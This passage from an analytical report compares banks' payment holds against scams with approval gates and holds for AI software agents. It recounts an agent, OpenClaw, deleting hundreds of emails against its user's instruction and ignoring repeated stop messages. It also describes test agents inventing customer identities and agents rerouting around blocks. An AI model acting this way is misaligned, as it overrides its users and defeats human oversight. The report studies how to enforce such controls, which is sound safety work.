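Frontier's best evidence that the refund requirement mattered is a comparison of firms. The five firms whose customers had lost the most to scams, relative to the amount they sent, cut those losses by 43% to 88%. At the five with the lowest losses, the change ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise. The firms with the most to gain from better controls tended to improve most. Some of this would have happened anyway, because a firm with an unusually bad year is likely to have a more ordinary one next.

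Even if the requirement did cause the fall, it did so by giving banks a reason to improve all their controls at once. After a review led by its chief executive, one firm that had not previously refunded most victims introduced machine-learning models, holds on high-risk payments, closer monitoring of incoming money, clearer name checks, new warnings and customer education. Its losses were about 50% below its own forecast. This result doesn't show how much the holds contributed, and a comparison with a forecast is weaker evidence than a comparison with a similar group of firms or customers.

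National changes overlapped in the same way. More firms joined Confirmation of Payee in October 2024, when the refund requirement and the power to hold payments also took effect. Fraud might have grown without any of these measures, in which case the 21% understates how much they prevented.

Losses to impersonation, romance and invoice scams fell, while losses to purchase scams stayed close to their earlier level and the number of purchase scam payments rose by more than 10%. This is weak evidence that holds and phone calls helped reduce losses, since banks seldom use them on small purchases. Better monitoring of large payments could produce the same pattern without any holds.

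There is also some evidence that reviewing more payments prevents more fraud. One firm roughly tripled the number of alerts its investigators reviewed each week during 2025, and by its own estimate, the value of fraud it prevented almost tripled too. If that estimate is right, the extra reviews prevented nearly as much fraud per alert as the original ones, and the firm had previously been checking too few payments.

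### Waiting alone and waiting with a check

Any benefit in the American and British results comes from waiting and checking together, so neither country's evidence shows what a wait achieves by itself. American firms have to investigate the withdrawals they hold, and British banks may hold a payment only for as long as they need to contact the customer or someone else who can help. Akesson and colleagues' experiment doesn't isolate the wait either, because the button to save a payment for later appeared alongside other buttons.

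A delay alone may do little, because some victims take months to discover a scam. About a fifth of the losses in Frontier's 2023 data were discovered more than six months after the payment. A customer who will believe in a false investment for another 18 months will still believe in it after a four-day hold if the bank says nothing. To be useful, a hold has to lead the customer to discover the scam sooner.

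A delay alone is most likely to work against scams that depend on urgency. In one common scam, a caller tells an older person that a grandson is in jail and needs money immediately. An hour's delay may be enough to stop this, but only if the grandparent uses it to phone the family. The bank is relying on the customer to think of checking the story.

The American results also suggest that the benefit comes from involving another person. Reports of abuse fell more in counties where older people were more isolated. This fits the idea that an adviser's questions matter most to someone who would otherwise have discussed the withdrawal with nobody. However, isolated people are also more exposed to abuse, so there may have been more of it to prevent in those counties.

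The person or record the bank consults must also be independent of the deception. For the forged hosting invoice, that means calling the hosting firm on the number printed on an old invoice. The hold needs to last only until someone at the firm answers.

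## Building a hold that stops a software agent

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to delete, but to take no action until she told it to. It started deleting emails anyway. She wrote "Do not do that" from her phone, then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". According to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces with a screenshot of the messages, the agent carried on until she had run to the computer it was using. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records that it deleted hundreds of emails.

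The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation, replacing older messages with a shorter version that fit into the model's input, and the instruction was lost. Yan uses the case to show that telling a model to wait does not necessarily mean that anything will enforce the wait. The stop messages had the same weakness, because they reached the agent as more text in its conversation and no other program acted on them.

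A bank can hold a payment because the money can leave only through the bank's own systems. A hold on an agent's action needs the same control over the route from the model's decision to its effect.

### Putting the stop outside the model

One way to get that control is a proxy, a program between the agent and the server that provides its tools. Yan's proxy receives each tool call and forwards it, blocks it or prompts the user. The proxy still has the rule if the model loses an instruction, and the email service receives a delete command only if the proxy forwards it.

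However, a proxy can block only calls to the tools behind it. Yue's agent was deleting mail by running commands in a terminal, so a proxy in front of a separate email tool would have missed the deletions. The control has to cover every way the agent can carry out an action, a requirement security engineers call *complete mediation*.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) compares several ways to hold an agent's actions until they are approved. A developer can wrap each tool in about 20 lines of code that request permission from a separate program, the gate, and act only if the gate releases the action. But if the developer forgets to wrap a tool, it acts without permission and nobody notices. A stronger method is to have the operating system block the tools' network access to everything except the gate. An unwrapped tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to act over the network, so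 the developer finds the mistake. Network limits don't prevent a tool from changing files in a shared folder, so file access needs separate restrictions.

### Faults in agent frameworks

Many developers build their harness on a framework, a library that supplies the basic loop and ways to pause for approval, cancel a job or set a time limit. Khan tested whether these controls stop an agent in six widely used open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

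The main tests were tiny workflows with no language model. In each, a tool wrote to a log the moment it took effect, so the log showed whether that happened during a pause or after a cancellation. Every framework failed at least one test.

| Fault | What it would do in the branch-and-invoice job | Frameworks with the fault | Repair at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parallel action finishes while another awaits approval | The payment goes out while the developer is reading the prompt about the branches | All 5 that can ask before an action runs | Hold each consequential action until someone decides on it |
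| An action runs twice when the job resumes | The agent pays, pauses to ask about the branches, then pays again after the answer | 2 of the 5 tested, both versions of LangGraph | Give each action a fixed identifier and release it only once |
| An action takes effect after a cancellation | The developer sees that the job has stopped, and then the branches disappear | All 6, in at least one common set-up | Refuse anything further from a cancelled job |
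| An action takes effect after a timeout | The job reports that it ran out of time, and then the payment goes out | 3 of 6 | Cancel the job at the gate when time runs out |

CrewAI reported a timeout only after the late action had finished. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoided this problem by not allowing time limits on tools it could not interrupt.

The parallel fault is the most serious because the person's rejection comes too late, however quickly they answer. The framework pauses the branch of work that asked for approval, but not others that started in the same step. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph to find the limits of this fault. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps or the 363 actions that depended on the approval did.

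In practice, this can happen only when a model requests both actions at once. Khan chose three tasks that tended to produce such requests and ran each task 100 times with each of four models. An action took effect during the pause in 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model. This happened in every run in which a model requested the actions together, a total of 215 out of 1,200 runs.

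These models are no longer the newest, and on ordinary customer-service tasks they mostly looked things up in parallel but made changes one at a time. The fault is therefore probably uncommon in everyday use. But when Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent effects, such as releasing software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Deleting branches and paying an invoice is such a job. A newer model might act in sequence, but the framework would not enforce that order.

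Khan found 13 reports from other users in public bug trackers that support some of these results. They cover repeated actions, failed cancellations and the missing pause for parallel work. None described a parallel action that took effect while someone was deciding, although a user might not notice this or might blame the tool.

### Making the hold reliable

With the gate in place, no action went through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. In a separate test on 20 customer-service tasks, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes and typically added about a millisecond to each. Khan built both the gate and the tests, and 20 tasks are too few to show how the gate would affect ordinary work.

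Protection against repeated actions depends on how the identifier is chosen. If the framework creates a new identifier at every retry, the gate treats each retry as a new action and could release the same payment twice. An identifier based on the content, such as the invoice number, stays the same across retries. An identifier as broad as "pay the hosting firm" would make the gate refuse a second genuine invoice in the same job, but the developer would at least see the refusal.

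A hold also needs a default for when nobody makes a decision. Khan tested a timer that rejects the action when the limit passes, after which even a valid approval has no effect. If the gate itself is down, the wrapper around the tool blocks the action. Both defaults can leave a real bill unpaid, but the developer can usually fix that more easily than a payment to a fraudster.

Finally, an approval can go out of date during the wait. Suppose the developer approves deleting a branch, and a colleague adds work to it before the agent deletes it. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, study this gap between what an agent saw and what is true when it acts. Stopping the agent whenever a version number has changed would also block safe actions, because harmless updates change the version too. The gate could instead check, just before deletion, whether the branch contains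 work that exists nowhere else.

### What the agent does after a block

When a control blocks an action, it can end the whole job or deny only that action and let the agent continue. Ending the job leaves the agent no chance to try another route, but it also means that one mistaken block ends a harmless job. Suppose a long job sends 500 harmless actions to auto mode's classifier, which wrongly blocks 0.4% of them. If the errors were independent and any block ended the job, the job would have about an 87% chance of being stopped by mistake.

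Claude Code therefore denies the action and lets the agent continue. The agent receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code falls back to manual approval, which Anthropic intends as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

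Denying an action and letting the agent try again makes sense when a safer version of the action exists, such as deleting only the local branches. It makes less sense when the attempt suggests something has gone badly wrong. If an agent tries to send a password file to an unknown address, an attacker may be directing it, and there is little reason to trust its next two attempts. A designer can set the system to end the job at once for a short list of actions like this and allow another try for the rest.

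### Whether blocked agents still finish the task

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), the study of transaction-handling agents mentioned earlier, tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. In some versions, the same model also acted as a verifier that checked each action and sent it back for revision if it broke a rule. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed under 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

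This sounds as if blocking prevented the agents from doing their jobs, but they did no better without it:

| Model and setting | Safe and correct, no verifier | Safe and correct, verifier with the rules | Correct by any route, no verifier | Correct by any route, verifier with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
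| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

The main problem was that the agents made things up. When one customer was reluctant to share identifying details, the agent looked up "John Doe" at postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted this as proof of identity. An audit found invented or untraceable details in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop conversations. The verifier can't have been catching 94% of these, so its high score probably reflects the violations it could recognise. It judged the conversation as text and could not reliably trace where a customer's details came from.

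The study therefore shows that a verifier of this kind failed to make weak agents safe, not that blocking made them worse.

*OSGuard* (2026), a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, also found that a guardrail changed little. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe success, halted another unsafe run, and halted one run that would have succeeded. The rate of safe success stayed at 62.2%.

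Fixed rules did better in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026). The researchers used airline tasks from a later version of the same benchmark, where the booking software carries out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. They added four checks written in ordinary code. Before a cancellation, for example, the code reads the booking and checks the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip.

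The checks raised GPT-4o mini's task success from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat found almost the same gain. Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation check, which was right all 161 times it blocked something. Another check was right only 5% of the time. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test. The checks added little in a shop setting where the tools already enforced their own rules.

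The two studies measure success differently. Reddy and colleagues looked at whether the booking records ended up correct, while the 5% figure also requires that the agent broke no rule. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because Sah and colleagues' verifier hardly changed the looser measure either.

The more important difference is what the agent still had to do after a block. If the rules forbid a cancellation, the booking should stay as it is, so blocking the cancellation is enough. If the agent has skipped an identity check, a block achieves nothing until the agent goes back and does the check properly. The fixed rules could also look up the facts, while the verifier was the same small model that had made the mistake.

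Two other systems give the agent more help with the next step. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that checks the order of actions, such as whether the agent confirmed who a customer is before opening their order. If a proposed call breaks a rule, the system makes the model generate another. With this system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 100% of the time, up from 77.4%, and its task success rose from 71.8% to 75.2%.

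In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan, and a proof tool checks it against the rules before any action runs. If a monitor later blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan to see which permitted steps remain. Across 207 tasks and four models, the system broke none of the rules and completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best alternative. People had checked these rules and expressed them in formal logic, so the result doesn't show whether the system prevents harm that nobody had written a rule against.

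Some of these research systems would be unsafe as holds. The gate in *Think Before You Act* (2026) improved all eight agents tested on phone-support tasks but had mixed results on airline tasks. After sending a change back twice, it lets the next attempt through unchecked. Sah and colleagues' verifier stops blocking after three rejections, and Reddy and colleagues' checks allow an action if their own code crashes. These choices keep an experiment running, but in a payment system, giving up after a few rejections would let an agent succeed just by asking again.

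### Staging and rollback

A designer can let the agent continue and keep the effects of its risky actions provisional, instead of making it wait at each one. This is called *staging*, and YoloFS does it for an agent's file changes.

*Cordon* (2026) extends the idea to actions outside the machine. It treats the whole task as a transaction, the database term for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Local changes can still be undone, and outside actions wait in a queue. The system checks the whole group before releasing any of them, including what information went into each action and who authorised it. This could catch harm that arises only when actions are combined. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) describes smaller units and checks the work after each cycle. If a cycle fails, the system undoes its effects or compensates for them.

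Some actions cannot wait in a queue. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) delays the effects that can wait, lets reversible outside actions happen immediately, and holds irreversible ones until the transaction commits. If the task fails, the system discards what it has not released and tries to reverse the rest. In tests with deliberately introduced faults, this made recovery cleaner. But it contains irreversible actions only if someone has classified them correctly. An email tool mislabelled as reversible will send its messages immediately.

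Staging also fails when the agent needs a real result to continue. For example, it can't forward the hosting firm's receipt while the payment is still in a queue. A person or a system still has to judge the staged actions, and a person given a list of 50 changes at the end of a long job may approve it as carelessly as they would have approved 50 prompts.

Another problem with rollback is that other people may already have reacted to the agent's action. The developer can restore a deleted shared branch after an hour, but a colleague may have spent that hour rebuilding the lost work. Rollback is a good second safeguard for actions inside the user's own environment, but a poor substitute for a hold on payments and messages.

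### The branch-and-invoice job, state by state

Suppose the branch deletion and the £2,400 payment both go through an external gate, and the invoice shows a new account number:

| Event | Shared branches | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests both actions at once | Held for the developer | Held until someone phones the hosting firm |
| The developer learns that two branches contain a colleague's work, and says no | Rejected | Held |
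| The agent deletes only the local copies, which git can restore | Rejected | Held |
| The harness crashes, restarts and repeats both requests | Still rejected | Still held, as a single payment |
| The hosting firm confirms its new account number | Rejected | Approved |
| The gate finds the amount and account number unchanged | Rejected | Released |
| The bank's reply gets lost and the agent tries again | Rejected | Refused as a duplicate |

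If nobody had reached the hosting firm before the time limit, the gate would have rejected the payment and the harness would have told the developer that the bill was still unpaid. If the developer had cancelled the job during the phone call, the gate would have dropped the payment and refused any later attempt. Once the gate had released the payment, cancelling the job would no longer have stopped it.

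In the last row, the gate has released the payment but can't determine whether the bank carried it out. As Zheng and colleagues note, a reply can time out after the change has gone through. The agent should therefore look up the payment's status at the bank, and the gate should allow a second attempt only if the first one failed.

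## What interruption costs legitimate users

In the branch-and-invoice job, the hosting firm really had changed its account number, so the hold on the £2,400 payment was a false stop. The developer had to make a phone call, and the hosting firm had to wait for its money. The hold was still sensible because nobody could have told a genuine change from a forged one without that call.

Costs like these take several forms and fall on different people:

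| Cost | At a bank | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | A house buyer's deposit arrives a day late | An overnight job stands idle until someone answers a prompt |
| Abandoned transactions | A customer gives up on a purchase after several warnings | The agent drops a step, and the user may not notice |
| Staff time | Investigators review alerts and phone customers | Developers read prompts and work out why an action failed |
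| Exclusion | A bank freezes the account of someone it wrongly takes for a money mule | A security tester's authorised work keeps triggering blocks |
| Safeguards switched off | A customer moves to a payment method with fewer checks | A developer turns off the permission checks |

The last of these is easy to overlook because it shows up later, as harmful actions that a control would have caught.

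### What British banks spent

Frontier Economics estimates that the UK's refund rules for scam victims and the publication of banks' fraud figures together cost payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. Of this, £31 million to £42 million is for fraud detection and prevention. The rest is for handling claims, settling disputes between firms and reporting to the regulator, which are not costs of interrupting payments. The total excludes refunds, and the overall amount firms refunded did not change.

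Subtracting this cost from the £73 million fall in yearly scam losses leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier also tried adding an allowance for scams that victims had not yet discovered and subtracting the growth in scams that send money abroad. With both adjustments, the result ranged from a net loss of £4 million to a net gain of £8 million.

The cost estimate is rough because Frontier scaled it up from a survey of 17 firms that handle 75% of Faster Payments, and those firms found it hard to separate spending on the new rules from spending they had already planned. The estimate also covers only costs to the firms and leaves out the customers whose payments they stopped by mistake.

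### The unpriced cost to customers

Firms told Frontier that they had added warnings, questions, pauses and freezes. One said it had frozen more payments than ever, which it called an annoyance for customers. Most of the new friction falls on riskier payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges or foreign accounts, and on customers whom firms consider vulnerable. Frontier lists the resulting harm to customers among the costs it could not quantify.

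The regulator had tried to price this harm before the rules took effect. In the cost-benefit analysis for Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023), it noted that 25 organisations wanted it to take more account of delayed and declined payments. None of them supplied an estimate. The regulator therefore assumed that banks would delay 10, 20 or 30 genuine payments for every fraudulent one, and worked out the interest on the delayed money:

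| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine payments delayed per fraudulent one | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Length of delay, in working days | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Yearly interest rate | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| Cost per year | £2 million | £9.6 million | £30 million |

In the medium case, £500 million of fraud implies £10 billion of delayed genuine payments. Three working days' interest on that sum, at 8% a year, is £9.6 million. By December, the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment scams* (2023) had narrowed the estimated range to between £6 million and £25 million.

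This method gives no value to the customer's time, which is what most people would mind losing in a delay. If someone spends half an hour on the phone to release a £200 payment, the total rises by only a few pence of interest. The regulator probably overstated the length of a typical delay, though, as it acknowledged.

Putting a price on customers' time could change the overall result. If each false stop costs a customer £5, as in the earlier invoice example, 3.4 million to 5.8 million extra false stops a year would cancel out the whole net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. At about 35,000 scam payments a month, even the regulator's lowest ratio of 10 false stops to 1 scam payment implies 4.2 million false stops a year.

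Some benefits weren't given a monetary value either. Frontier estimates that there were about 34,800 fewer scam cases a year, and most victims suffer lasting distress even if they get their money back. The true balance could therefore be better or worse than the published one. The British figures show that banks spent less than the fall in fraud was worth, but not that the friction was worthwhile for the people who experienced it.

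### How many payments a longer hold would touch

When UK Finance argued for longer holds, it estimated how many payments they would affect. Banks' systems raised alerts on 0.04% to 0.2% of payments, and UK Finance assumed that one alert in ten would need a hold lasting beyond the next business day. At those rates, between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 5,000 payments would be held that long.

The paper gives much lower odds, between 1 in 1,367,092 and 1 in 6,835,461. These look like numbers of alerts mistakenly written as odds. If banks handled about 3.4 billion payments, roughly a year of Faster Payments at the time, then 0.04% of them would be 1.37 million and 0.2% would be 6.84 million. Quoting the printed odds would understate the effect of longer holds by a factor of at least 50.

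At the volume of payments in the year to March 2026, the corrected estimate is about 226,000 to 1.1 million long holds a year, on scams and genuine payments combined. It assumes that one alert in ten leads to a long hold, so the real number could be quite different. It leaves out the other nine, although banks hold those payments too while staff review them.

HM Treasury relied on UK Finance's alert figures to assess the likely effects of the power to hold payments. It first estimated that between 16 million and 27 million payments might trigger an alert. After correcting a spreadsheet error, it revised the estimate to between 2.7 million and 16.4 million. Mostly because of this correction, the estimated benefit to business fell from £33.1 million a year to £9.3 million.

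The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews such assessments for the government, had sent back the first version, partly because it gave no figure for what using the power would cost banks and overlooked businesses whose genuine payments would be late. The revised version discussed both problems but gave a figure only for the very small cost of learning the new rules. One reason the committee accepted this was that banks would use the power only if it benefited them. That reasoning covers a bank's own costs but not those of customers whose payments are delayed, because they have no say in whether the bank uses the power.

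Most holds could be short. One bank that was willing to hold payments for longer told UK Finance that, of the alerts that proved to be scams, it resolved 92% on the same day. Up to 5% took longer than the next business day. UK Finance expects the longest cases to be mainly investment, romance and impersonation scams, which can involve very large sums. A bank could therefore reserve multi-day holds for payments that fit those patterns and lose little protection on the rest.

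### False stops for each fraud caught

The British evidence contains no measured figure for how many honest customers a bank stops for each scam it prevents. Frontier reports that firms supplied no comparable data on how many payments they hold, how often those holds are wrong or how many genuine payments they delay. UK Finance does not compile figures on the scams that banks prevent. The regulator's figures of 10, 20 and 30 are assumptions rather than findings.

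Other measures can suggest whether friction has done serious damage, but none is very sensitive. In the first year of the refund rules, the number of Faster Payments grew by 12% and their value by 8%. These figures show no clear sign that customers are abandoning the system, but use might have grown faster with less friction, and it could keep growing even if a small group of customers had a much worse experience.

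The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, told Frontier that it received relatively few complaints about delays, though Frontier does not give a number. A customer has to complain to the bank before going to the ombudsman, and few people will do that over a payment that goes out the next morning. Some customers who did complain later decided that the bank had acted in their interests.

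One firm said it held more payments after the rules began but has since resolved them faster and stopped fewer genuine ones. This suggests that some of the disruption to legitimate users lasts only while a bank adjusts a new control. However, the firm was describing its own performance and gave no figures.

### Transactions that never finish

Another bank told UK Finance that it cancels a suspicious payment if it has not resolved the alert by the end of the next business day. Out of every 100 alerts, it resolves 62 in time and cancels the other 38 payments. Customers resubmit 8 of those, and the bank never finds out what happened with the remaining 30.

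Some of the 30 must be scams that the wait prevented. Others may be genuine purchases that the customer gave up on, or payments, possibly scams, that went through another bank. As with payments abandoned after a warning, the bank can't count all 30 as prevented fraud.

Some direct evidence that extra steps put off genuine customers comes from Open Banking, which lets another company, such as an online shop's payment provider, start a payment from a customer's bank account. One provider showed Frontier payments that took between 6 and 16 screens. It also reported that the share of payments customers completed fell by about 10 percentage points after one bank began asking customers to use a card reader the first time they paid a shop this way.

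Customers paying established shops are rarely being scammed, so most of the lost payments were probably genuine. However, this provider has a commercial interest in fewer checks, and its overall completion rate stayed roughly stable. The result shows that a burdensome check can drive customers away at one bank, but it is weak evidence about the whole market.

Business customers can lose more from a single stopped payment. A late payment from a company may leave its staff unpaid or hold up a supplier or a property sale. The interest lost on the money would be a tiny part of the harm.

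An agent's user may not notice an abandoned transaction. PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce May Force New Focus on False Declines* predicts that when a bank declines an agent's purchase, the agent may drop it, try another shop or change the order without telling anyone. PYMNTS is a trade publication and has no measurements behind this prediction, but coding agents already do something similar when they look for another route after a block. When a harness reports on a finished job, it should therefore list the actions that a control stopped. Otherwise the user won't complain or appear in any count of false stops.

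### Customers and work that look risky

Banks aim friction at particular groups, so an average across all customers understates the burden on those groups. One firm told Frontier that it concentrates on customers who are less comfortable with technology and on older people with large balances. This is a reasonable way to find scams, because fraudsters target the same people. But an honest 80-year-old moving savings between investments may be questioned repeatedly, while most other customers are never questioned.

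The most serious harm to legitimate users is losing access to an account. Firms reported freezing and closing accounts they suspected of receiving stolen money, and making it harder to open new ones. A consumer organisation described a scam victim who could hardly leave home and depended on online banking, so a freeze harmed them a second time. Another customer lost access to online banking after a £13 payment to a shop, though Frontier notes that this may have been an isolated case.

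Frontier concludes that the risk of banks shutting out legitimate customers is limited. Its evidence includes statements from several large banks, which make these decisions, that they did not expect much effect on access. The regulator was more careful. It expected a small effect overall but accepted that the effect on some people could be substantial.

Agents' legitimate users are most likely to be interrupted when their work resembles misuse. Classifiers that look for hacking interrupt authorised security testers far more often than people building a shop's website. A false-stop rate averaged over all users will look low even if the product is nearly unusable for the testers. Designers should measure the rate separately for each kind of work, and banks could do the same for age groups and types of payment.

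### Developers who turn the checks off

Developers can turn off an agent's permission prompts with one setting, an option bank customers don't have with fraud controls. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. It also found that 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command.

The 62% includes users who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command, which may have been a sensible choice. The 25% is more worrying because it covers whole sessions, though some of those may run on disposable machines where an agent can do little damage. Anthropic did not measure why users chose the mode.

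Users can also remove most of the protection without formally bypassing it. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node script, which in practice allows nearly anything.

A control only protects the sessions in which it is running. Anthropic's paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If users did equally well in real work, but a quarter of sessions had no prompts, they would stop about 10% across all sessions. A stricter control can protect people less if it leads more of them to turn it off. For example, one that catches 90% of harmful actions but leads half its users to turn it off stops 45% overall, the same as one that catches 60% and leads a quarter to turn it off.

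Automatic review may give users less reason to bypass checks. The payroll software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing them. The classifier has denied at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May, which Anthropic describes as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate tasks.

A count of denials cannot show that, because it includes false stops. At launch, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false stop, so false stops alone could produce a figure like Gusto's. To find out, someone would have to review a sample of the denials and judge whether each was right.

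### Whether fewer interruptions mean more work

Anthropic reports that auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests among business customers that have adopted it. Anthropic presents this as a benefit of reducing overhead, but the difference may have more to do with who uses auto mode.

Anthropic did not assign people to auto mode at random, and it does not describe the group it compared them with. People who choose a mode for long, unattended jobs are likely to rely heavily on agents already. They may work on projects with good automated tests, where it is safer to leave an agent alone, or at companies that are pushing staff to use AI more. Such users would probably submit more pull requests in any mode. They may also submit more simply because each pull request is smaller.

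Time spent answering prompts is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If it did, users who approve actions by hand would lose a fifth of their working day to prompts. At about 8 seconds each, that is more than 700 prompts in eight hours, but Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds a day.

Idle time could account for more. A prompt that takes 8 seconds to answer may leave the agent idle for 20 minutes while the user is in a meeting. Auto mode would avoid most of those waits, so it could plausibly increase output, but the 25% figure can't show by how much.

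### The cost of a million actions

The 8-second figure comes from Yan's study, in which people who decided on every action took an average of 7.9 seconds per prompt. Automated review cut the number of prompts by 44% but the total time by only 16%, probably because the model had removed the easiest decisions. Writing standing rules first did not reliably save time.

People also wrongly stop legitimate actions. Participants who had to approve each action completed 94.1% of the actions their tasks required, so they rejected about 1 in 17. With automated review, participants completed 96.9%.

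Now suppose that a team's agents take a million actions a year and that an hour of a developer's time costs £50. The team could prompt a developer about every action, or it could use an automatic control that stops 0.4% of them by mistake. The cost of the second option depends on what a developer has to do after each stop:

| Arrangement | Interruptions a year | Time for each | Hours a year | Cost a year |
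|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on every action | 1,000,000 | 7.9 seconds | 2,194 | £110,000 |
| Stop 0.4%, and a developer answers a prompt | 4,000 | 7.9 seconds | 9 | £440 |
| Stop 0.4%, and a developer investigates | 4,000 | 5 minutes | 333 | £17,000 |

Prompting for every action takes more than one person's full working year. Each mistaken stop would have to waste 33 minutes before the automatic control took as much time. The comparison leaves out the time agents spend waiting, so it understates the time lost to prompts. If each prompt waited an average of two minutes for an answer, the agents would be idle for about 33,000 hours a year.

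Developers can reduce the cost of prompts by answering them without reading them. At one second each, a million prompts would take 278 hours and cost about £14,000, less than investigating the 4,000 stops. But the prompts would then provide almost no protection, because nobody would be checking the agent's actions.

Prompts and auto mode's classifier also differ in how many harmful actions they stop. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, the agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions a year. Prompts would stop about 136 of them at the rate Anthropic's testers achieved, using about £800 of developers' time for each one stopped. The classifier would stop about 830 at its launch accuracy, and if developers spent five minutes on every false stop, they would waste about £20 of time for each harmful action stopped. Running the classifier also costs money, although Anthropic no longer charges for it on most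 of its subscription plans.

These totals depend most on the assumed five minutes. A developer who sees only that an action failed may need longer to find out why. If the message shows the action, the rule that stopped it and a permitted alternative, one minute may be enough, which would cut the yearly cost of false stops from £17,000 to about £3,300 without any change to the classifier.

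## How fraudsters get around payment friction, and what carries over to agents

Payment friction loses some of its effect as fraudsters learn how it works. One payment firm told Frontier Economics that when a system changes, fraudsters respond within a couple of days. Frontier also cites Balasubramaniam and colleagues, who studied 1.19 million posts on criminal forums and found more discussion of circumvention after firms deployed new anti-fraud technology.

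### Coaching the victim

Most payment friction is meant to make customers reconsider, so fraudsters prepare them for it. *The psychology of scams*, by the UK consumer organisation Which?, draws on interviews with 20 victims of bank transfer scams. Scammers had often coached them to ignore their bank's warnings. A fraudster can also give the victim a harmless reason for the payment, in case the bank asks. According to a Which? policy paper, many victims did question the scammer or try to check the story, but they already believed it by then and still did after their checks.

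Twenty interviews can show how coaching works but not how common it is. The industry's yearly fraud figures don't show that either, because they group scams by type and payment method, not by whether the victim had dismissed a warning.

Coaching can even convince victims that approving a payment will stop it. *Watch out for the 'hybrid' payment scam that banks refuse to refund*, by Cavaglieri, describes how some fraudsters who already have a victim's card details start a payment, then phone posing as the bank and say that approving it in the banking app will block it. The victim reads the prompt and approves the payment because they understand that it is fraudulent.

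Bank staff who meet the customer can sometimes notice signs of fraud that a prompt would not reveal. In April 2025 two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who arrested both men. The call was part of a scheme that trains branch staff to spot such cases. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025. But victims made only about 1% of that year's APP scam payments in a branch.

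### More payments, but not always smaller ones

A fraudster can also have the victim send the money in several payments, each of which may look ordinary. UK Finance counts both scam cases and the payments within them, which gives a rough measure of this. These are the six types of scam with the largest losses in 2025:

| Type of scam | Payments per case, 2023 | Payments per case, 2025 | Average payment, 2023 | Average payment, 2025 |
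|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 3.3 | 3.8 | £3,230 | £3,870 |
| Purchase | 1.4 | 1.5 | £390 | £450 |
| Advance fee | 2.1 | 3.5 | £610 | £700 |
| Impersonation of police or bank | 2.9 | 3.2 | £2,570 | £2,890 |
| Invoice | 1.4 | 1.6 | £11,410 | £11,080 |
| Romance | 9.5 | 9.7 | £920 | £640 |
| All APP scams | 1.8 | 2.1 | £1,100 | £1,110 |

Victims were making extra payments more than they were splitting large ones. The average payment barely changed overall, while the average loss per case rose from about £1,980 to £2,320. If fraudsters had mainly been splitting the same sums into smaller payments, the average payment would have fallen.

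Romance scams are the exception. In 2020 the average case involved 5.7 payments of about £1,350 each, and by 2025 it involved 9.7 payments of about £640. UK Finance attributes this to criminals building trust over time and usually asking for small amounts first. The smaller payments may therefore reflect how the deception works more than any attempt to stay below a bank's threshold.

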